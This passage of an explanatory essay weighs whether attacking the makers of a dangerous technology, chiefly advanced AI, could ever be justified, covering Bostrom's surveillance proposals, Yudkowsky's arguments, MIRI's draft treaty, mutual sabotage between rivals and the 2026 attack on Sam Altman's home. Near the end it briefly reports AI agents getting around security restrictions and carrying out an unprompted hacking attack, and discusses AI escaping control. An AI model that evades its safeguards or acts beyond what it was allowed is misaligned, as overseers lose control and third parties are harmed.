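- **Preventive policing.** States would need to stop almost anyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software watches the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. At about $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1 percent of world output.
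- **Global governance.** Some institution would have to stop states from racing to build dangerous weapons, striking first or leaving others to bear the costs of safety.

Bostrom thinks policing and global governance together would give the broadest protection. Neither requires killing the makers, but both could lead to serious abuses. He mentions the possibility of locking up anyone judged, on unreliable evidence, to have more than a 1 percent chance of trying to destroy a city. He expects the public would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter if several cities had already been destroyed. Imprisoning each of those hundred people would have to be justified as a lesser evil.

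Bostrom acknowledges that despots could use the surveillance system against rebels, and that constant surveillance might make people afraid to say anything unusual. If extremists captured a world government, there would be no rival country to show that life could be better. He suggests building the system in advance and keeping it mostly switched off, but admits that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". If a would-be tyrant had a 1 percent chance of seizing the system each year, the risk would add up to about 40 percent over 50 years.

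The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance. Bostrom argues that the possibility of a black ball is a reason to favour surveillance and global governance, and a stronger reason the more likely his hypothesis is to be true. He doesn't say that their benefits outweigh their dangers.

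### Who pays for a mistake?

The options also differ in how certain their harms are, whether anyone can undo them, and who suffers if the danger turns out to be imaginary:

| Option | Harm from the option itself | Who loses if the danger was imaginary | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerate everything | None beyond the existing risk | Nobody | Yes, until a catastrophe happens |
| Halt | Certain loss of income and new products | Makers and would-be users | Mostly |
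| Halt and removal | Certain loss to owners as well | Makers, owners and users | Partly, by rebuilding |
| Wreck the factories | Certain loss of property, possible deaths | Owners, workers and users | Partly, but not any deaths |
| Kill the makers | Near-certain deaths | The dead, their families and users | No |
| Mass surveillance | Certain loss of privacy, possible tyranny | Everyone it watches | Perhaps not, if a tyrant controls it |

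If existing instances are beings with interests of their own, destroying them is as hard to undo as killing the makers.

An expected-value reasoner could object that certainty has no moral importance in itself, because a death that results from a risk the state took matters as much as a killing by its agents. But certainty still affects how far the state can trust its calculations. The state may know fairly well how many people an attack will kill, while its estimate of how many the attack will save depends on guesses about politics and technology.

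Reversibility favours a halt over killing, because a government can lift a halt if researchers show that the technology is safe, or turn to harsher measures if the halt fails. Reversibility doesn't by itself favour doing nothing, because a catastrophe is also irreversible. Toleration would be the worst choice for people who get none of the technology's benefits but would die in the catastrophe.

Even a halt is only partly reversible, because people may die waiting for what the technology would have provided. Suppose the rival's technology would also lead to medicines that saved 20,000 lives a year. A ten-year halt would then result in 200,000 deaths. At the original risk of 10 percent, the halt would still be worthwhile, because it would prevent 800,000 expected deaths. At a risk of 1 percent, it would prevent only 80,000, assuming it cut the risk by the same proportion. The halt would prevent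 more deaths than it caused only if the risk without it was above 2.5 percent.

The state could reduce this loss by exempting the medical research, if the useful and dangerous parts of the technology can be separated. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes a 1955 essay in which the mathematician John von Neumann argued that they often can't, because useful and harmful techniques lie so close together. Where they can't be separated, an attack that delays the technology also delays the medicines.

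People may never agree on whether the risk is above 2.5 percent. Nielsen, writing about artificial superintelligence, gives two reasons that also apply to other technologies. The most convincing argument that a technology is dangerous would describe exactly how it could cause a disaster, but responsible people hesitate to publish that. And if an argument is convincing enough, people may act in time to prevent the disaster, so nobody finds out whether the warning was right.

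This dispute affects whether a halt is worthwhile, but not which of the state's two plans leaves more risk. If every risk in the original example were a tenth as large, proposing a halt would leave an expected risk of 0.6 percent, and attacking first would leave 0.69 percent. To choose between those plans, the state needs to know more about how its rival would react to the killings than about the technology.

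## How has the question been argued about advanced AI?

Some people expect artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost every mental task, to kill everyone on Earth. The best known of them is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. He thinks that nobody knows how to control such a system, and that if control fails once, people may not survive to learn from the failure.

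For years, critics of this view have said that anyone who really believed a few companies were about to kill eight billion people would be attacking those companies. Some conclude that the believers are insincere, and others that the belief is too dangerous to spread. One version of the argument adds that all morality comes from human beings, so if preventing human extinction doesn't justify violence, nothing could.

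None of this is evidence about AI. As Yudkowsky points out, a belief can be true even if somebody could use it to argue for violence. The challenge also assumes that an attack would reduce the danger, which most of the replies dispute, and that nothing less harmful would reduce it as much.

### Would an attack buy safety?

Yudkowsky gave his fullest reply in an April 2026 essay, shortly after an attack on the home of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. He argues that the makers of AI are replaceable at every level. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to close his laboratory, Google would appoint someone else. If Google gave up AI research, its researchers would join other companies. If one company collapsed, others would buy the chips it had planned to buy. No single researcher is essential either, because many people are looking for the missing idea and someone else would make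 progress a few months later.

He also argues that stopping part of the work saves nobody. Closing one coal-fired power station leaves slightly less carbon dioxide in the air, but closing a twentieth of AI research wouldn't save a twentieth of the world's people, because a superintelligence built anywhere could kill people everywhere. It wouldn't give them a twentieth more time either, since research doesn't slow down in proportion to the number of researchers who leave.

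Yudkowsky applies this reasoning to lawful measures too. When politicians asked him about a proposed national ban on new data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI, he replied that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from a data centre abroad. The politicians later added to the proposal a rule against exporting AI chips to countries without similar restrictions.

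This is a strong argument against anyone who hopes to stop AI by killing one executive. But one of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that a small delay has some value if governments might use it to reach an agreement, so he could more easily defend the claim that violence is worse than the peaceful alternatives. This weaker claim is enough to show that an attack is unnecessary, and it doesn't require proof that the attack would achieve nothing.

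Yudkowsky asks how sure a parent must be that a child has terminal cancer before the parent starts killing puppies. He answers that it doesn't matter how sure the parent is, because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. A reader objected that puppies have no connection with cancer, whereas Altman helps bring about advanced AI, so people who consider attacking him probably think they would be removing a cause. The reader suggested a closer comparison, a man who kills cigarette smokers to keep his daughter's cancer from coming back. Smokers are connected with cancer, but killing them doesn't help his daughter.

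### Would violence make things worse?

*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, an essay written before the attack on Altman's home, argues that violence would increase the risk of extinction. It predicts that the Chinese government would stop dealing with any movement linked to violence, which could end the already slim chance of an international agreement. Executives who feared for their lives might hurry to finish their work. Companies would cite security to cancel outside audits and would treat worried employees as possible threats. Over time, cautious people would avoid the field, leaving it to the people least concerned about risk.

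The essay also argues that people who think extinction is almost certain still have something to lose. If the chance of extinction rises from 98 to 99 percent, the chance of survival halves. It therefore matters where the remaining chance comes from. A pessimist might give humanity a 5 percent chance of survival, with 4 points from a possible treaty and 1 point from luck. If an attack made the treaty a quarter less likely, that chance would fall by one point, and the attack would have to double the chance of being lucky to make up the loss.

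Several commenters were unconvinced. One observed that the essay assumes attacks would target researchers and says little about attacks on chip factories or training computers. The same commenter thought a violent group could stay separate from the mainstream movement, as some radical environmental groups have, without doing much damage to moderate campaigners. Another pointed out that people who favour terrorism are unlikely to correct mistakes in an essay against it. The author replied that they had used two AI systems to check for errors, and that the feedback from one included a request for the best case for violence, which the author left out for fear that somebody would quote it out of context.

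The essay describes plausible ways for violence to backfire but gives little evidence of how large the effects would be. Its claim that a single violent act would probably brand the whole movement as extremist permanently seems too strong. In the experiments on outsiders' support, people who read about violence were hardly less supportive than people who read about neither tactic. Five months after the attack on his home, Altman publicly agreed that companies should control the pace of AI development, so the attack had not made it impossible to support that idea in public. An attack that killed somebody might have had a very different effect.

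### Is "it would not work" the same as "it is wrong"?

Many people dislike it when someone tells a potential killer only that his plan would fail, because the speaker seems ready to approve if the odds improve. After Yudkowsky's essay appeared, some people asked whether he would support terrorism that really could stop AI. He denied having said he would and referred them to his 2008 essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*.

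In that essay he argues that evolution has made people good at finding noble reasons for doing what benefits them, such as seizing power for the good of the tribe. Someone who concludes that a terrible act would serve the greater good should therefore suspect her reasoning. Human beings need a firm rule against murder, even if a perfectly reliable mind might not.

This is a good reason never to act on such a conclusion, but it concerns the killer's unreliability and doesn't address whether the victim would be wronged. Killing Altman would wrong him unless he were liable to be killed, and on McMahan's account nobody is liable to a harm that would prevent nothing. The objection that killing him would not work is therefore moral as well as tactical.

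It can't be the whole case, however, because an attack on a company's office could kill receptionists and security guards, who have done even less to lose their rights. Their deaths would need a lesser-evil justification even if the attack did slow the company down.

Some campaigners give both answers. They say that trying to murder an executive is evil for the ordinary reasons, and add the argument about consequences for people who are no longer persuaded by those reasons. That seems sensible. A threshold deontologist would still have to admit that killing one person could be permissible if it were certain to prevent extinction and were the only way to do so. But she can condemn every real attack, because no real attacker has had anything close to that certainty.

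### A ban that governments enforce

Yudkowsky wants governments to be willing to use force. In a March 2023 article in *TIME* magazine, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on the large training runs that companies use to make new AI systems, with no exception for governments or armies. Countries would track every advanced chip sold and, if necessary, "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He thought they should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs elsewhere.

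Critics have often shortened this to a call to bomb data centres. He objects that a private bomber would destroy one data centre and leave the others running, whereas the airstrike would protect a ban already working elsewhere. He has also withdrawn a spoken remark in which he imagined a treaty enforced with nuclear weapons, and now says conventional weapons would be enough.

He argues that the main moral difference between lawful force and private attacks is that people can predict and avoid lawful force, as the 200 specialists could under a ban. He accepts that predictable laws can still be very unjust. He hopes Altman will have only the force of the law to fear, and will avoid even that by not building a superintelligence.

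One reader doubted that this distinction separates states from everybody else. When the English Parliament fought Charles I in the 1640s, the reader argued, its force was legitimate because it kept to rules the king was breaking. Some governments also use force quite unpredictably. If that is right, a government's order isn't enough to make a strike on a data centre legitimate, and the strike must also follow known rules.

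MIRI has drafted a treaty that tries to supply those rules. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run using more than 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of the estimated number used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Owners of advanced chips would have to move all but small groups of them into monitored data centres. Members would also ban research that could make superintelligence easier to build. People could keep using current AI systems judged to be safe.

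The draft treats superintelligence anywhere as a threat to every member. It starts with milder measures, such as trade restrictions. If these seem unlikely to work against an urgent threat, members could sabotage or destroy AI hardware, including in countries that had not joined. They would claim a right of self-defence under the United Nations Charter.

### When the target has signed nothing

That claim is the plan's weakest point in law. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so a country outside the ban would not breach it by training an AI. The UN Charter allows self-defence only against an armed attack, and a training run is not one. Bombing such a country's data centre without the Security Council's approval would be an act of war against a state that had attacked nobody. The Council could approve the bombing if none of its five permanent members vetoed it, which is more plausible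 if the United States and China have already agreed to the ban.

Yudkowsky imagines North Korea stealing chips and building a secret data centre. The United States and China would explain that they were frightened for their lives, ask North Korea to shut the data centre down, and destroy it with conventional weapons if North Korea refused. Yudkowsky doubts that North Korea would use its nuclear weapons, but he would not let that possibility stop the strike.

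Whether this is reasonable depends heavily on the odds. Suppose the strike has a 5 percent chance of starting a nuclear war that kills 20 million people, or one million expected deaths. If the data centre had a 1 percent chance of producing an AI that killed eight billion people, leaving it alone would mean 80 million expected deaths. If the chance were one in 100,000, it would mean only 80,000. The expected deaths are equal when the chance of extinction is one in 8,000. Anyone who thinks the chance is smaller than that will see the strike as a reckless act of war, even on a simple count of lives. A larger chance would favour the strike on that count, but its supporters would still have to address the rights of the people inside the building.

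Yudkowsky thinks stating the threat plainly makes a strike less likely, because wars often start when one side fails to understand what the other will do. He suggests that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he misread Britain's polite diplomatic warnings. A reader replied that Hitler relied on his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, who assured him the British were bluffing. Clear wording may not help if the other side thinks the threat is a bluff.

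He also points to nuclear weapons as proof that countries can restrain a technology without a world dictatorship. But governments agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only after Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis showed them the danger. If governments need a similar shock before they act on AI, and Yudkowsky is right that the first disaster could be the last, the nuclear example gives little reason to expect them to act in time.

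### Sabotage between rivals

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, describes a world without such a treaty. If one country tried to gain sole control of the most powerful AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert interference, then move on to cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. The three authors call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think the great powers are already in this situation. They want countries to state their limits clearly and to build large data centres away from cities.

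Nuclear deterrence is easier to operate in one respect than deterring AI projects by threatening sabotage. A country retaliates after a nuclear attack that everyone can see, but it would have to sabotage a rival's AI project before the project succeeded, so it must judge from outside how close the rival is. If both sides fear being too late, each has a reason to strike early, as in Schelling's model of mutual fear. The threat of sabotage also depends on rivals noticing a bid for power, so it gives less protection against an accident in a project that nobody thought was close to superintelligence.

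The proposals would have very different effects on makers, production and existing systems:

| Proposal | Makers | New production | Existing systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private attack on an executive | Some may die | Continues | Keep running |
| Yudkowsky's 2023 ban | Unharmed if they obey | No large training runs anywhere | Large groups of computers close, but nobody has to delete trained systems |
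| MIRI's draft treaty | Unharmed if they obey, but barred from some research | Banned above a limit and monitored below it | Those judged safe stay in use |
| Mutual assured AI malfunction | Not the main targets, but strikes could kill some | Continues until a rival decides to stop it | Keep running unless sabotage hits their computers |

Production and existing systems are harder to separate than the table makes them look. The same data centre can train a new AI and run an old one, so bombing it disrupts both. But the bombing doesn't permanently remove a trained system if a copy exists elsewhere. Existing systems can also help engineers build their successors, which is a reason for governments to monitor how people use them.

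Yudkowsky is willing to tolerate current AI systems because he doesn't think they could kill everyone. But he argues that Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos could have brought down the American power grid if someone had misused it or it had escaped control. On that view, existing systems need close supervision even if nobody trains another. If any of them are conscious, shutting them down would also raise the same questions as suspending or destroying other beings.

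### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Shortly before 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco. The gate caught fire, but nobody was hurt. About an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan, at OpenAI's headquarters. According to Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home*, the authorities allege that he smashed the glass doors with a chair and told security that he meant to burn the building down and "kill anyone inside".

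Federal prosecutors also say that he was carrying a document about "our impending extinction". The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing* quotes a sentence from it in which the writer said he had to "lead by example" if he was going to urge others to kill. Artvoice's *Daniel Moreno-Gama Was Arrested Outside OpenAI With Kerosene And A Hit List* (2026) reports that the document called for killing AI companies' chief executives and investors.

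San Francisco prosecutors brought charges against him including attempted murder, attempted arson and possession of a destructive device. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, called the attack "an attempt on Mr. Altman's life", according to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). In a separate case, federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with an explosive and possessing an unregistered destructive device. In May he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson (Rodriguez, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*, 2026).

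His public defender, Diamond Ward, says prosecutors have overcharged him and that the case is "a property crime at best", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). In June, police were investigating whether anyone had helped him and trying to identify a woman who had phoned his hotel, according to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026).

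At a hearing on 8 July, the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. The court heard that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which lets some defendants receive treatment instead of a trial, but his lawyers were not asking for it at that stage. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that Ward said Moreno-Gama had acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack.

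The lawyers' disagreement matters morally as well as legally. Burning a gate to frighten its owner is much less serious than trying to kill him. But a fire at a house at 4 a.m. can easily spread to people who are asleep, including people who have nothing to do with AI. And if the threat at the headquarters was real, it covered anyone in the building, such as a cleaner. Even a theory that made Altman liable to harm would not justify endangering these other people. If the defence is right about the psychosis, Moreno-Gama may himself have been barely responsible.

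Two days later, somebody fired a shot from a moving car outside the same home. Police arrested two people on suspicion of negligently firing a gun, an accusation that doesn't imply they were trying to hurt Altman or stop AI.

### Do warnings of extinction incite violence?

Moreno-Gama had been active two years earlier on an online forum run by PauseAI, which campaigns to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems. After the attack, PauseAI banned him and said that violence against anyone was "antithetical to everything we stand for". The Future of Life Institute, another group that campaigns against dangerous AI, also condemned the attack.

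Stop AI, a protest group more willing to break the law, also forbids violence, including property damage. In 2025 one of its former leaders disappeared after suggesting he might turn violent towards OpenAI. Another campaigner called AI companies to warn their security teams.

Some critics nevertheless blamed the people who warn about extinction. They argue that if thousands of people hear that a company is about to kill their children, one of them will eventually attack it, even if the speakers call for peace. Altman took a milder position in a blog post that included a photograph of his family. He wrote that fear about AI was justified but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

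Yudkowsky replies that leaders of a movement should ask their supporters to be peaceful, and do, but that nobody can guarantee the behaviour of every disturbed person who hears them. If the chance of a violent reaction were enough to forbid a warning, nobody could warn the public about any serious danger. He adds that some supporters of faster AI development taunted campaigners for not being violent, both before and after the attack, and he thinks they did so because violence by campaigners would help their own side.

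He has the stronger argument about the warnings themselves. A false sense of safety can also kill people, and the public can't judge a danger that nobody is allowed to describe. But speakers can still choose to criticise what a company does without describing its staff as murderers, and to tell frightened listeners what peaceful action would help. People who insist that anyone who truly fears AI would use violence can also choose their words carefully, since an unstable listener might accept that argument and act on it.

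Moreno-Gama's reported Instagram username, "butlerian_jihadist", suggests that people can also find such ideas outside the AI debate. It refers to a war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. Herbert probably named the war after Samuel Butler, who wrote *Erewhon*.

### Makers who ask for limits

In 2026 several of the makers called for limits or paused their own work, which made it harder to treat them simply as opponents of a halt. In August OpenAI said it had stopped part of its training for two weeks. The Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported that in September it paused training of its most capable models after its agents got around security restrictions. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation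 between countries. Altman agreed that companies needed to pace their work. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down.

These statements can count against the makers as well as for them. A maker who says publicly that his product could cause a catastrophe can't later claim that he saw no danger, so on a responsibility account his warnings may make him more responsible. Critics can also point out that a two-week pause is short, and that a company may ask for rules mainly to burden its competitors.

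But the same warnings weaken the case for attacking him. If makers say they would accept a binding limit, a government can offer them one, and an attack would be hard to call necessary. Killing an executive who supports a slowdown could also put someone who opposes it in charge of the company. Employees who might have reported a safety problem or refused to continue their work would have less reason to trust people outside the company.

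The government may be the larger obstacle. According to the L.A. Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026), the Trump administration has rebuffed calls to regulate AI because it thinks regulation would harm growth and competition, even though technology executives have warned of catastrophe. Someone who considers attacking the makers because they have captured the state has to explain why some of them are asking for rules that the state won't impose.

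Wang helped write the paper on mutual sabotage and joined Meta in June 2025 to lead its work on superintelligence. Many other makers are not executives. A researcher at the same company may study how to control AI, or may have joined because she thinks a careful person should do the job. A private attacker who treated them all alike would probably hit some of the people most likely to make AI safer.

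### If the danger is overstated

Not everybody accepts that extinction is a serious possibility. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, much as electricity did, because organisations take time to adopt new tools. They also argue that people can limit what an AI is allowed to do even as it becomes more capable. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, doubts that systems like today's chatbots will ever reach human-level intelligence.

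Narayanan and Kapoor also think strict worldwide limits would create dangers of their own, because enforcing them would concentrate power in a few governments and companies, where one failure could affect everybody. They would put more effort into resilience, such as better computer security and defences against disease, which would help whether or not a superintelligence ever existed. Other critics worry that talk of extinction distracts politicians from harms AI is already causing, and helps companies by making their products sound more powerful than they are.

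On these views, the case for attacking makers fails because there is no catastrophe to prevent. Even stopping production would be hard to justify if it delayed useful medicines to avoid an imaginary danger. Some people add that everyone alive today will eventually die without a great advance in medicine, which they hope AI will provide.

The events of 2026 make the calmest version of scepticism harder to hold. In July, supposedly isolated AI agents carried out a hacking attack without being told to. The attack doesn't show that a future system will kill everyone, and a sceptic can reasonably call it a security failure that engineers can fix with better barriers and closer monitoring. But if the sceptic is wrong about a more capable system, there may be no chance to add the barriers afterwards. Governments don't have to settle that disagreement before requiring companies to report such incidents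 and let outsiders inspect their work, since both sides have reason to want those measures.
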